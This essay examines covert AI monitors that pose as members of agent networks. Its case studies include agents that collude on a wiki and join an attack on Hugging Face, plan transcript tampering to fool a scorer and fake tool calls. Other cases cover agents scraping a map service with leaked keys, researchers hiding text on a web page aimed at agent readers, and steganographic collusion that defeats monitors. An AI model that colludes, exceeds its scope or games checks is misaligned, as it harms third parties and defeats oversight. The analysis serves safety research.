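# Covert AI monitors that take part in the agent networks they watch

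## What a covert monitor is and why outside observation may not be enough

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Agents form an agent network when they can affect one another through messages, shared files, markets or public pages. A covert monitor is an AI agent that reports on such a network while passing as an ordinary member of it. The nearest human counterparts are undercover police officers and ethnographers who join a group without saying that they are studying it.

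Some agent networks are created deliberately. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of live agents. Other networks form against their operators' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 that found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

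Testing each agent alone would not have been enough to predict how that group would behave. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson concludes from the year's incidents that safety properties that hold for single agents often do not hold for groups. This is a reason to watch whole networks, but it is less obvious that anyone needs to watch them from the inside.

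### Hidden or open, watching or taking part

Whoever sets up a monitor decides whether the watched agents can tell it is there and whether it only reads or also acts. All four combinations occur, though people tend to assume that a hidden monitor must also act.

The best example of open watching is the administrator of a little-used German wiki where OpenAI agents gathered in May and June 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of collusion.wiki, documents the episode. The administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. One agent noticed and made a backup page that the deletions would reach last. The administrator was doing more than watching, and the deletions made the administrator visible to the agents.

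From 21 June, visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the same wiki's pages unannounced. Outsiders know about this hidden watching only because the site logs addresses.

In open participation, researchers talk to agents as researchers. *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks, is a loose example, since a person who talks openly to an agent may still hide what the conversation is meant to test. Hidden participation has one recent and rather makeshift example. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers and a Claude agent ran what looked like a data service and used it to question agents running on Tencent Cloud.

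Hiding a monitor raises the problem of consent, even if the monitor only reads. Letting it take part adds the problem of influence, which would exist even if everyone knew who the monitor was. A covert monitor raises both problems, so it needs a stronger justification than either a hidden reader or an open participant.

### What two investigations learned without joining

Two investigations from the summer of 2026 show roughly how much outside observation can reveal. They differ mainly in what the investigators could read.

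collusion.wiki reconstructs much of what the agents did from about 18,000 public posts alone. The agents were working through timed series of questions, usually five, with generous time for the first and as little as about a minute for each later one. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share techniques. The first successful edit came on 24 May. On 16 June agents began addressing one another directly and activity jumped, and on 22 June it stopped abruptly, apart from two days in early July. The posts also show how fast ideas could spread. On 20 June one agent posted a trick, and another reported success with it fourteen minutes later. collusion.wiki also recovers most of the deleted pages, because the wiki stores every edit above a minimum length, but a few are permanently lost.

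They acknowledged that the posts left several questions open. They expected the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, to reveal much more about motive and strategy, but it stayed inside OpenAI. They did not know whether the task was part of training or testing. They inferred from the timing that OpenAI had probably intervened to stop the activity. The agents' origin was also an educated guess, which OpenAI later confirmed. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that confirmation and put the number of distinct self-given names at 3,700. The posts alone do not show how many agents there were, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

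Others who worked from public data ran into similar limits. Volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, but for most of the new sites they could read the posts but not identify who ran the agents. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work by the security company Asymmetric Security on related activity that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. Some records had been lost or were unavailable, and the team could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data.

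Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had much better access. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board behind the Hugging Face attack. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

The transcripts changed the findings in at least three respects. First, they mostly resolved the investigators' initial doubt about whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, because the fuller set of transcripts let them trace virtually any message to its writer.

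Messages alone can also mislead an observer about motive. The agents' reasoning indicated that they broke into a company that hosts test data mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, though the break-in looked like a hunt for answer keys. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI ran no such check. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and wherever the investigators saw a reason for this in the text, the target was the scorer and not a human reader. Someone with only the messages could easily have reported an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff.

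Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The transcripts also showed that they recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but gave helping their peers as a reason to join anyway.

This is about as good as outside observation gets, and it still had gaps. Around 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but a better fake would have been harder to find. There was so much text that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The team could not query the main model involved, and its task did not include asking whether the agents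 would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Deep access also did not guarantee wide coverage. According to collusion.wiki, the final reports on the Hugging Face incident do not explicitly mention the German wiki, which people with access only to the posts brought to public attention. Together, the two teams established who did what and when, and in the Hugging Face case largely why, without placing anyone in either network. A covert monitor has to offer more than these investigations did.

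### What a participant could add

A private channel is the clearest candidate for what outside observation may miss. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a study from November 2026, a group of agents talks in public for four rounds and then votes between two options, while a hidden subset colludes. The monitor gets unusually rich data: every public message, plus each agent's activations (the model's internal numerical states) as it writes. It can't see the private channel or the agents' instructions. Yet in some comparison groups agents coordinate honestly in private, and in others they are told to collude and refuse. The monitor has to distinguish these cases from collusion using only the public messages and activations, while a member of the private channel could do so by reading the private messages.

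The same problem is harder in networks that span several operators. A report by the Australian Government (2026) on risks and controls for multi-agent systems sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one end, a single organisation governs and can reach every agent. Once agents deal with counterparties from other organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

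*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) puts this into mathematical form. Two or more operators run *N* agents on shared infrastructure, and some of the agents try to coordinate on a secret, such as which of them should win a given round. The monitor sees messages, tool calls and timing for a subset of the agents. For agents that it does not operate, it has no access to weights, activations or private prompts. It must then choose between two hypotheses:

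- H₀: nobody colludes, and the observable messages follow an innocent distribution P₀.
- H₁: some agents collude, and the messages follow a distribution P₁ that depends on how they encode the secret.

The colluders try to pass as much information as they can while keeping P₁ close to P₀. If they succeed completely, P₁ = P₀ for everything the monitor observes, and no test on those observations does better than guessing. A monitor that accepts a false-alarm rate of α will then catch true collusion at a rate of at most α, and more data of the same kind does not help. A participant that holds the code escapes this bound because it can read the secret directly, without relying on a statistical difference. But the colluders have to share the code with it, and what a monitor does to earn that trust may well be the most troublesome part of covert monitoring.

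Some conduct appears only in response to an offer. On the board behind the Hugging Face attack, some agents acted as recruiters, seeking out agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that put their own tasks at risk. An observer can record how the agents they approached responded, but has no such evidence about agents that nobody approached. A monitor can fill in the missing cases by making offers itself, but then it is doing more than gathering evidence, because the agents might never have received such offers otherwise.

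Imagining a covert monitor on the German wiki helps show the limits of this gain.

A covert monitor would have read the same posts as everyone else, without access to the other agents' chains of thought, a limitation collusion.wiki also reports. The monitor could have asked the agents about their motives, but their answers would have been more messages, written for someone they believed was a peer.

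### Who might run one

How much a participant adds depends on who sends it, because the likely candidates start with very different access.

A developer such as OpenAI can read the prompts, tool calls and reasoning of its own agents, and can often run the same model again under changed conditions, so a covert monitor would add little inside its own systems. The developer tends to give too little attention to what it can already see. According to the collusion.wiki timeline, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June 2026. Responders traced it to evaluations and decided that the run could continue. The attack on Hugging Face followed within two weeks. A covert monitor would have given the same people one more alert to judge.

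A platform has access to whatever passes through it, which can include private messages and deleted pages, and it largely decides how much of this to keep. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that platforms log by default communication between agents, with timestamps and routing; actions such as bids, prices and calls to other software; and reads and writes to memory. A platform that does so can read many channels that outsiders cannot, so it needs covert monitors only for channels that agents set up elsewhere and for offers that nobody has yet made.

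Outside researchers have the most to gain from covert monitors because they usually start with only public posts and cannot demand logs or stop a run. Police start with the same posts but can seek records through legal process, and some forces already use AI personas to talk to human suspects.

| Who runs the monitor | What they can usually see already | What joining might add |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, actions and reasoning of its own agents | Contact with agents that other operators run |
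| Platform | Traffic on its own service, as far as it keeps logs | Channels elsewhere; responses to offers |
| Outside researcher | Public posts | Private channels; answers to questions; responses to offers |
| Police | Public posts, and records that they obtain by legal process | The same as for a researcher, and possibly evidence for a prosecution |

The groups that most need a covert monitor therefore tend to have the least authority to act on what it finds. Researchers need one most but can do little except publish, while developers, who can shut their agents down at once, need one least.

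As of early December 2026, no public record describes a deployed AI agent that oversees an agent network while passing as one of its members. The closest cases are improvised. The contact with the agents on Tencent Cloud used a service that posed as a useful stranger rather than a fellow member. Eicher and colleagues believe it was the first contact between an outside party and a running rogue fleet. Axios reported that, after the wiki report came out, the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had an AI agent search the web for traces of similar groups. That agent searched from outside. Claims about how covert AI monitors affect the networks they join are therefore inferences for now, drawn partly from incidents with no known undercover agent and partly from human undercover work.

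Anyone who wants to deploy a covert monitor has three questions to answer. How much would the monitor's presence distort the behaviour it reports? Could it entrap agents into misconduct, or drive a group to escalate further than it otherwise would have? Which of the agents, their operators and the people who use the same pages would it deceive, and could any of them have consented?

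## How a monitor gains and keeps its cover

A covert monitor depends on its cover, the identity and conduct that make it pass as an ordinary member. It has to get into the network, persuade the other agents that it belongs, do enough for them that they share information with it, and eventually leave. There is no public record of an AI monitor going through all these stages, so the evidence for each one comes from a different case, and some of it is thin.

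### Being admitted

In February 2026 Eve Washington, writing for The New York Times, sent a bot called EveMolty into Moltbook, a site where humans can read but not post. She told the bot to read the site and then ask other bots how they used Moltbook. The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves?*, a reprint of Washington's article, describes the next three days. Washington gave the bot its own laptop so it could not reach personal files, and she approved every message before it went out. The bot wrote every word and mostly chose its own topics.

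Joining the site took little more than a profile, and a monitor that never posted would not have stood out. More than 2 million bots had profiles a week after the launch, but at the site's peak Washington counted only about 21,000 accounts a day that posted or commented, roughly one in a hundred. However, a silent monitor would have learned only what a human visitor could read.

Private groups are harder to enter, and their members notice a newcomer sooner. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* shared two private servers on the chat service Discord, one with four agents and one with two. Whoever runs such a server has to let the monitor in, so its operator must either tell that person about the monitor or deceive them too.

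Even in so small a group, silence can be normal for a while. These agents ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to chat, memory and other tools. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and suppresses the reply if nothing does. A monitor can follow the same pattern until another member asks it something directly, at which point it has to answer.

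### Being believed

EveMolty picked up the jargon of Moltbook within days. Bots there kept asking one another for "receipts", meaning proof of what they had done, and EveMolty was soon asking for receipts in its own headlines. When Washington interviewed it afterwards, it said it had adopted the jargon "so other bots take me seriously". Washington was sceptical and thought the bot was just copying patterns in the posts around it.

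A monitor gets part of its cover automatically, because language models imitate what they read. But the imitation may also change what the monitor looks for. EveMolty wrote that Moltbook's incentives had nudged it from a general observer into a "receipts auditor". On Moltbook, a bot gains "karma" when other bots upvote its posts, so it posts more in the style that got upvotes. To get its posts read, a monitor has to write what the group rewards, and it probably has to vote and comment as well.

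Washington had time to approve each message because nothing on a forum is very urgent. On the German wiki where OpenAI's agents gathered, some questions had a time limit of about a minute. A monitor that waited there for human approval would have answered too late to help anyone, and its regular delays might have given it away.

A monitor's style can also give it away. Investigators tried to identify the model behind the Tencent Cloud agents by comparing the style of the agents' code. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026) that 19% of the labels in the code contained the word "claude", but the style was closest to Tencent's Hy4 and Zhipu's GLM. Agents could in principle check a newcomer's style in the same way. The obvious remedy is to run the monitor on the same model as the other members, but then it may share their blind spots.

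It is less clear how closely agents examine one another. The agents on the German wiki noticed that someone was deleting their pages. One of them posted a warning on 19 June, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, but it was about the deletions, not an impostor.

*Agents of Chaos* offers mixed evidence on how easily a monitor could gain and keep its cover. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one case involved a person posing as an agent's owner. But in another case an agent rejected an attempt at manipulation, and in another, agents coordinated over suspicious requests to browse their configuration files. Those files hold an agent's persona, its operating instructions and a profile of its user, so the requests most useful to a monitor may also be the ones that make agents confer. The study also documents agents spreading damaging claims about others, which suggests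 that a rumour about a spy could spread whether or not it was true.

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, by computationalphilosopher, looks more closely at how a team treats a member that works against it. In this small experiment, six agents studied random networks and wrote up the results. One agent coordinated, and the others took turns across runs as auditor, report writer or leader of one of three simulations. In six of the eleven runs, an agent called F also had private instructions to enforce five distortions of the data and wording, presented to it as scientific standards.

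The outcome depended on F's role. In one run where F led a simulation, the auditor read F's code and caught the distortion before F produced any output. The coordinator escalated six times, F kept refusing, and the team submitted an incomplete study without F's data. In another run, F and the coordinator wrote scripts that kept undoing each other's changes. But when F was the report writer, it openly documented one of its distortions, and the auditor checked that the numbers were consistent and signed off.

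This is weak evidence, because it comes from eleven runs with one small model on one task, and it involves a saboteur rather than a monitor. In the messages that computationalphilosopher quotes, the other agents complain about F's work but don't accuse F of being a plant. Still, the experiment points to a real difficulty. A monitor in a team like this can't stay silent, because each member has a part of the job that nobody else is doing. To avoid helping the team misbehave, it might stall or hand in code that doesn't quite work, but a teammate who reads the code will see something very like sabotage. Doing good work makes its cover safer but also helps the team with whatever it is doing.

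F's model also refused direct instructions to commit scientific fraud, and complied only when the experimenter disguised them. An operator could have the same problem with a monitor, because the underlying model might refuse to lie about who it is, or might admit to being a monitor when a peer sincerely asks.

### When agents suspect a test

Agents can become wary without identifying the monitor if they suspect that the situation is a test. According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), at least one of the agents that researchers contacted on Tencent Cloud in October 2026 thought it was in an evaluation sandbox or a benchmark. One case does not show how common such suspicion is, but a monitor has to allow for it.

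Cover is hard to maintain around agents that suspect they are being tested. A free service that appears just when an agent is stuck, or a stranger with no history who asks good questions, is the kind of thing a test designer would invent. To seem real, a monitor needs a past that holds up when checked, tools that work, and ordinary errors and delays. It has to keep all of this consistent for as long as it stays, because an agent that already suspects a test needs only one detail that does not fit.

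The other problem is how to read what the monitor sees. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the agent suspects a test, and let *m*ₛ and *m*ᵤ be the rates of misconduct among suspicious and unsuspicious agents. The monitor observes the mixture:

*m* = *s* × *m*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × *m*ᵤ

Suppose, for illustration, that agents are suspicious in 90% of cases (*s* = 0.9) and that a monitor records misconduct in 2% of all cases. If the monitor can't tell which agents were suspicious, the misconduct rate among the unsuspicious ones could be anything from zero to 20%, because they make up only 10% of the cases and could account for all of the misconduct. Access to the agents' reasoning would help to separate the two groups, but an outsider usually doesn't have it. Even with that access, the monitor would need about 1,000 cases to find 100 in which the agent wasn't suspicious.

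Suspicion can make agents behave worse. Some of the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face became interested in tampering with their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. An agent that thinks it is being tested may also do things it would not do if it thought the consequences were real. So an agent may behave well in front of a monitor only for show, and any bad behaviour may be partly a response to the supposed test.

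### Being useful enough to be told things

The best evidence of what a monitor can gain by helping the agents it watches comes from the contact with the Tencent Cloud agents in October 2026. The people behind that contact belong to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that Axios describes as a Discord server.

According to FintecDaily, the researchers met at a hackathon that began on 3 October. They were counting traffic on urlquery.net, a public service that opens suspicious links in its own browser so security researchers can see what the links do. On 4 October it scanned Amap, Alibaba's map service, more often than any other site. Agents were packing their own programs into links so urlquery's browser would run them, and some of the results went to temporary inboxes. Tencent Cloud servers had created all 17 inboxes that the researchers could still inspect the next day.

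The agents were looking for answers to questions such as which entrance most people choose when they navigate to a given zoo, and what share of visitors choose it. For Chengdu Zoo, the answer was the north gate, at 71%. Amap displays these figures, but its bot defences blocked the agents, which sent more than 35,000 requests over eleven days. TMTPost reported that only five runs obtained the entrance shares, so an offer to supply them was valuable to the rest.

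The researchers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the fleet was still running. Two days later, according to TMTPost, they found a code comment in one of the agents' inboxes that used the word "fleet", the researchers' name for the group. They could not be certain who had written it, but the agents appeared to be reading about themselves.

The researchers responded by adding a passage to the report's web page in white text outside the visible area, where an agent that fetched the page would see it but a human reader would not. The passage advertised a free service that could obtain Amap data. According to Eicher and colleagues, it included a promise to forward requests to an agent that could operate a computer. In fact, the researchers and a Claude agent ran the service.

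About ten requests came in, for places that included Chengdu Zoo and Beijing World Park. FintecDaily reports that all ten were waiting the next morning, but TMTPost reports that the first arrived on the third night. The exchange that Eicher and colleagues published is from 7 October, which fits FintecDaily's account better.

In that exchange, the researchers began at 22:21 UTC by asking one agent which model it was, whether it was communicating with other agents and, if so, where. It replied just under seven minutes later but answered none of these questions. It said that it was an automated research agent, that its operator was verifying a public fact (the number of entrance tags Amap listed for a scenic spot), and that nothing sensitive was involved.

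The researchers wrote back 82 minutes later. They thanked the agent, gave it the three data points it wanted to verify, and asked about its environment. They suggested two standard commands, one that identifies the operating system and one that lists running programs, and told it to leave out keys, passwords and other secrets.

The agent again took just under seven minutes. It reported that the figures matched what it had found through its own channel and that its task was complete. It then disclosed that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct internet connection, and that its traffic went through a proxy that could read it. It declined to give details of its processes, routing or network settings, for security reasons.

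The other agents were similarly polite, and most refused to run system commands or describe their environment. Some claimed to be Claude, and some claimed to be running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They disagreed about whether they were in a benchmark, in some other evaluation, or just answering a user's question.

Tencent later said that the agents were there to evaluate third-party models and that its own Hunyuan models were not involved. Yue Chupeng (岳, 2026) reported in *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* that an informed person had confirmed the researchers' findings to National Business Daily. So the agents that mentioned an evaluation were apparently right, but the researchers could not have known from the conversations to believe them over the others. The claims to be Claude were probably wrong, judging by the comparison of code styles. One agent insisted that it was only checking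 public data, but some agents in its fleet had used another company's leaked access keys.

The most specific disclosure was the name of the sandbox, which mostly confirmed what the researchers already knew from the marker "hysandbox-ats" in the agents' web requests. An agent that had read the investigators' findings could also have been repeating them. The sample of about ten requests is small for a fleet that asked about 216 places, and it includes only agents that found the page and were willing to ask a stranger for help. The contact produced some new information about how such agents talk and what they refuse to say, but little about what they were doing.

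The case is more informative about trust. The offer was on a page about an investigation into these agents, and one of them told the researchers that it was a single session and "not the fleet you are investigating". That agent, at least, seems to have known who it was talking to, and it answered anyway. The agent in the published exchange compared the figures with its own before accepting them. If agents can check the help they receive, they may not care much who gives it, and a monitor that offers such help would then need very little cover.

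A monitor that is slow to help loses contacts, however. FintecDaily describes an agent that asked about Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without a reply, and then found the data on its own in a cached copy of the page. The researchers lost that conversation, though as far as anyone can tell, their silence did not expose them.

Such an easy exchange may not be possible elsewhere. The researchers never had to pass as members, and map data is fairly harmless to give away, although it did help an agent finish its task. On the German wiki, the useful contribution was an answer to a test question that each agent was supposed to solve alone. On the board behind the Hugging Face attack, it would have been a working technique for breaking into a system. More than 90% of the established agents there joined in, so a monitor that held back would have been one of about fifty at most, and the others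 probably would not have confided in it. To earn trust in a network that exists for misconduct, a monitor would probably have to help with the misconduct.

### Leaving

A monitor can leave most easily where members come and go anyway. Each run of the Tencent Cloud agents dealt with a single place, and the agent in the published exchange said thank you and declared its task complete. The researchers saw no trace of the fleet after 8 October, so they never had to withdraw from it. On Moltbook, the number of active accounts soon fell from 21,000 a day to about 2,400, and one more bot going quiet would not have stood out. In networks like these, a monitor might attract more attention by staying, for instance if it kept asking questions after every agent that started with it had gone.

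A monitor's cover is harder to keep among agents with lasting memory. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs that the agent can search, so other members may have a record of what the monitor asked, promised and delivered, and can review it after the monitor leaves. If the monitor stops replying in the middle of a shared job, the others will notice the unfinished work. If someone shuts down part of the network on the same day, the remaining agents have good reason to connect the two events. To keep its cover to the end, the monitor therefore has to finish its share of the work or hand it over, and give an ordinary reason for leaving, which means contributing more after it has already gathered the information it needed.

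Publishing the findings can also expose monitors that are still in place. The Tencent Cloud agents seem to have found the preliminary report within about two days. Eicher and colleagues later published how their hidden offer worked, along with advice for future contacts, and any agent that can browse the web can now read it. Agents may therefore recognise the method if another monitor tries something similar. Keeping the method secret would protect that monitor, but outsiders could not judge how much the monitor's own conduct had shaped what it reported.

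## What ethnographers learned about observers who join the group

Ethnographers study a group by spending long periods among its members, sometimes without telling them they are being studied. They join to see what outsiders cannot, but their presence can change the group, an effect called reactivity. Ethnographers have argued for decades about how to handle reactivity, and some of their best-known covert studies have turned out to be unreliable.

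### Four roles in the field

In 1958 the sociologist Raymond Gold, extending work by Buford Junker, described four roles that a researcher can take in the field.

| Role | What members know | What the researcher gains | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete observer | Nothing, since there is no contact | Little or no influence on members | Any chance to ask members what they meant |
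| Observer-as-participant | They are talking to a researcher, usually briefly | Direct questions | Time to notice and correct misunderstandings |
| Participant-as-observer | A researcher is joining in over a long period | Direct questions and long acquaintance | Some detachment, as friendships form |
| Complete participant | Nothing, since the researcher passes as a member | Access to what members hide from researchers | Freedom to ask or do what a member would not |

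A covert monitor is a complete participant, while the unannounced visitors who read the German wiki in June 2026 were complete observers. Open research usually falls between these two roles. In *Problems of Inference and Proof*, Becker (1958) classed a study of students as participant-as-observer work. The researchers interviewed students in quiet moments about what had just happened.

Hammersley and Atkinson (2007) point out in *Ethnography* that neither the complete observer nor the complete participant deals with people as a researcher, so nobody performs for the study, but it is also hard to question anyone. Hiding the research removes only one kind of reactivity, because members who don't know they are being studied still respond to a complete participant as a new member.

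A complete participant also has to do what members do. The anthropologist Gregor and his wife tried to live as villagers in a Brazilian Indian village, but gave up because hunting and fishing left them no time to ask questions. An AI monitor doesn't get tired, but it also has to stay in role. Scott, who secretly studied a church that taught magic, asked members about their backgrounds more than an ordinary member would. Five members of the church's council confronted her about the questions, told her they had read her diary, and threw her out.

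Hammersley and Atkinson doubt that a single scale from observer to participant is very useful, because it mixes separate choices: whether to deceive, whether to take an existing role or create a new one, and how central that role is. The role's centrality matters a great deal for a monitor. A bot that occasionally comments on Moltbook and an agent that audits a six-agent team could both be complete participants, but the auditor can change the outcome far more easily.

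### Over-identification with the group

A researcher who joins a group may start to see things as its members do. Ethnographers traditionally call this "going native", though a more neutral term is over-identification.

Joining a group can limit what a researcher is able to ask. In a 1952 account of research on a local trade union, Miller described becoming close to its leaders, who shared delicate information with him. Questioning their basic attitudes would then have damaged the friendship, so he dropped some of his most searching questions. He suspected the leaders might have encouraged the closeness to prevent such questions. He also lost the confidence of ordinary union members because he was close to the leaders.

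Over-identification can also distort the analysis. Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), a study of working-class boys at an English school, relied mainly on conversations with twelve boys who rejected the school's values. Hammersley and Atkinson argue that Willis largely adopted these boys' views and treated them as the views of the working class, although the conformist pupils the boys mocked were working-class too.

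Ethnographers disagree about whether a researcher should keep a distance. Jules-Rosette argued for total immersion and converted to the African church she was studying. Thorne (1979), who took part in the American draft resistance movement, noted that the standard advice to get moderately involved doesn't account for how much groups differ in the neutrality they allow. A strongly committed group may not tolerate a neutral member.

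AI agents show something similar, though probably for different reasons. EveMolty picked up Moltbook's preoccupation with receipts by taking part. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack never joined the network, but they still drifted towards the views of the agents they read about. So keeping a monitor silent would not be enough to keep it detached.

### Whether an observer's influence can be removed

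Social scientists once tried to collect data unaffected by the researcher, using two opposite methods. Positivists standardised their procedures, for example by having every interviewer ask the same questions in the same way. Naturalists sent the researcher to live close to the group and absorb its culture with as few preconceptions as possible. Hammersley and Atkinson object that the first method treats the researcher as an automaton and the second as an empty vessel, when no researcher is either.

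An AI monitor's training shapes what it detects, and its operator decides what counts as misconduct before monitoring begins. These influences remain even though the operator can give every copy the same instructions, which may make the monitor look like the automaton that positivists wanted as an observer.

Hammersley and Atkinson conclude that, because researchers belong to the social world they study, they can minimise their influence on it, monitor that influence, or use it as a source of information. People's reactions to a researcher may be as informative as their reactions to anyone else. Researchers can learn from these reactions by comparing data gathered with different amounts and kinds of influence. Sevigny did this in a study of college art classes by working as a student, as a tutor and in several research roles.

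The Tencent Cloud agent checked the researchers' map data before accepting it. The agent would not have reacted this way without them, but its reaction is still evidence of how such an agent treats a stranger's help. Using that reaction as evidence is an example of what exploiting reactivity could mean for AI.

A stronger position is that ethnographers partly construct what they write about, because they choose which events to include, whose words to quote and what kind of story to tell. This view is associated with *Writing Culture* (1986), a collection of essays edited by the anthropologists James Clifford and George Marcus. Some writers go further and conclude that the things described do not exist independently of the text.

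The weaker version clearly applies to monitors. Researchers called the Tencent Cloud agents a "fleet", which suggests that the agents were under a single command. A code comment later used the same word. If an agent wrote that comment, the researchers' description had become part of what they were describing.

Realists accept much of this but reject the stronger conclusion. O'Reilly argues that ethnographers should stay aware of their own role without giving up the idea of a real world to learn about. Hammersley and Atkinson likewise hold that a constructed account can still represent its subject, and can also be mistaken. This position matters most for monitoring. Reflexivity, meaning an observer's account of how their own presence and choices shaped the findings, is useful only if someone can check it.

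### *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known warning about observers who join a group comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, held meetings in East Lansing, Michigan.

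The psychologists expected that when the prophecy failed, committed believers who had one another's support would keep their belief and try harder to convert others. They reported that this happened. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change something to reduce the discomfort.

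The researchers posed as believers. Kelly (2025) went through their notes in a recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* names five paid observers besides the three authors. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* says the observers made up a third of the membership. Eight people would be roughly a third of the group of 25 to 30 that Festinger described in 1957. But the figure depends on who counts as a member, and the observers were not all there at once. One of them, Marsh Ray, first contacted the group on Christmas Day.

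#### How the observers got in, and how members took it

Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer known as Liz, told the Laugheads that she had met Charles before and had recently dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood. When she saw how much the story impressed people, she repeated it and gave the flood more emphasis. Within about a month she was a constant presence in the household.

Martin heard about Liz and the other East Lansing observer, Frank Nall, and retold their stories in detail. According to the observers' notes, Martin took the stories as independent confirmation of her beliefs. A follower in the Chicago area was similarly impressed when two other observers, Doris Bosted and Don Salzman, arrived unexplained. The researchers had come to measure the strength of the group's belief, but they had given the group new evidence for it.

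Riecken's position was more extreme. By November, Martin was calling him "Brother Henry" and the group was waiting for him to bring a message. In early December, Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had had a message. He deeply impressed one member by telling her that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods.

#### The night of the failed prophecy

According to Kelly, when no saucer came, Martin produced a new message to explain the failure. Riecken mocked it and pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed. He then walked out, and Charles Laughead followed. By Riecken's own account, his exit "precipitated" quite a scene in the house, where Martin wept and begged the group to stay together.

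Outside, Riecken said that he was struggling with doubt and asked Laughead for help. Laughead answered with a long speech, saying that he had given up just about everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took this as support for the theory. He went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write. In what became the "Christmas message," she wrote that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

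The speech and the message are both central to the book's argument, and a researcher prompted the speech and at least encouraged the message. Kelly goes further, saying that Riecken drove both. The notes support this fairly well for the speech, which was a direct answer to his plea. They are less conclusive for the message, because Martin had already tried to explain the failure before Riecken left and might well have tried again without him. We can't know whether she would have, because there was only one such night and Riecken was there.

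The observers continued to influence the group. Riecken later announced that he was the "earthly verifier", who would compare the members' accounts with what the aliens already knew, and he used this role to interview everyone. He also sealed a box of Martin's prophecies and gave it to Salzman. In the book, the box belongs to a believer called Mark, who wants his own papers out of it but will not break the seal. The book presents his reluctance as an example of belief that survived the prophecy's failure. If Kelly has identified the right box, the person guarding it was one of the study's observers.

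Liz also helped protect the group from outsiders. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Liz revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop the inquiry until she had checked with her superior. A university official later told the psychologist to drop it.

Over-identification does not explain much of this, because an observer can dislike the members and still strengthen their beliefs. Liz wrote that she hated one member and thought her stupid, yet she faked messages from aliens for her.

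#### What the archive does to the conclusions

The book's main claim depends on the group having recruited little before the prophecy failed and much more afterward. Kelly disputes both points. Before the failure, Laughead sent publishers a letter announcing the prophecy, and the book reports that apparently none of them had printed it. But *Roundhouse*, a magazine for flying saucer enthusiasts, had printed it in September 1954 and a second letter in October. The observers' own notes also describe members working hard to persuade five visiting teenagers that they were among the chosen.

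The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots. On 18 December, she spent over an hour and a half explaining them to an air force sergeant. The book places the first visit in a period of minimal recruiting and uses the second to illustrate how much effort the group was now putting into recruiting.

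Belief in the prophecy lasted at least a few days after it failed, but the group soon dissolved. Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defense of the failed prediction or the Christmas message in any of them.

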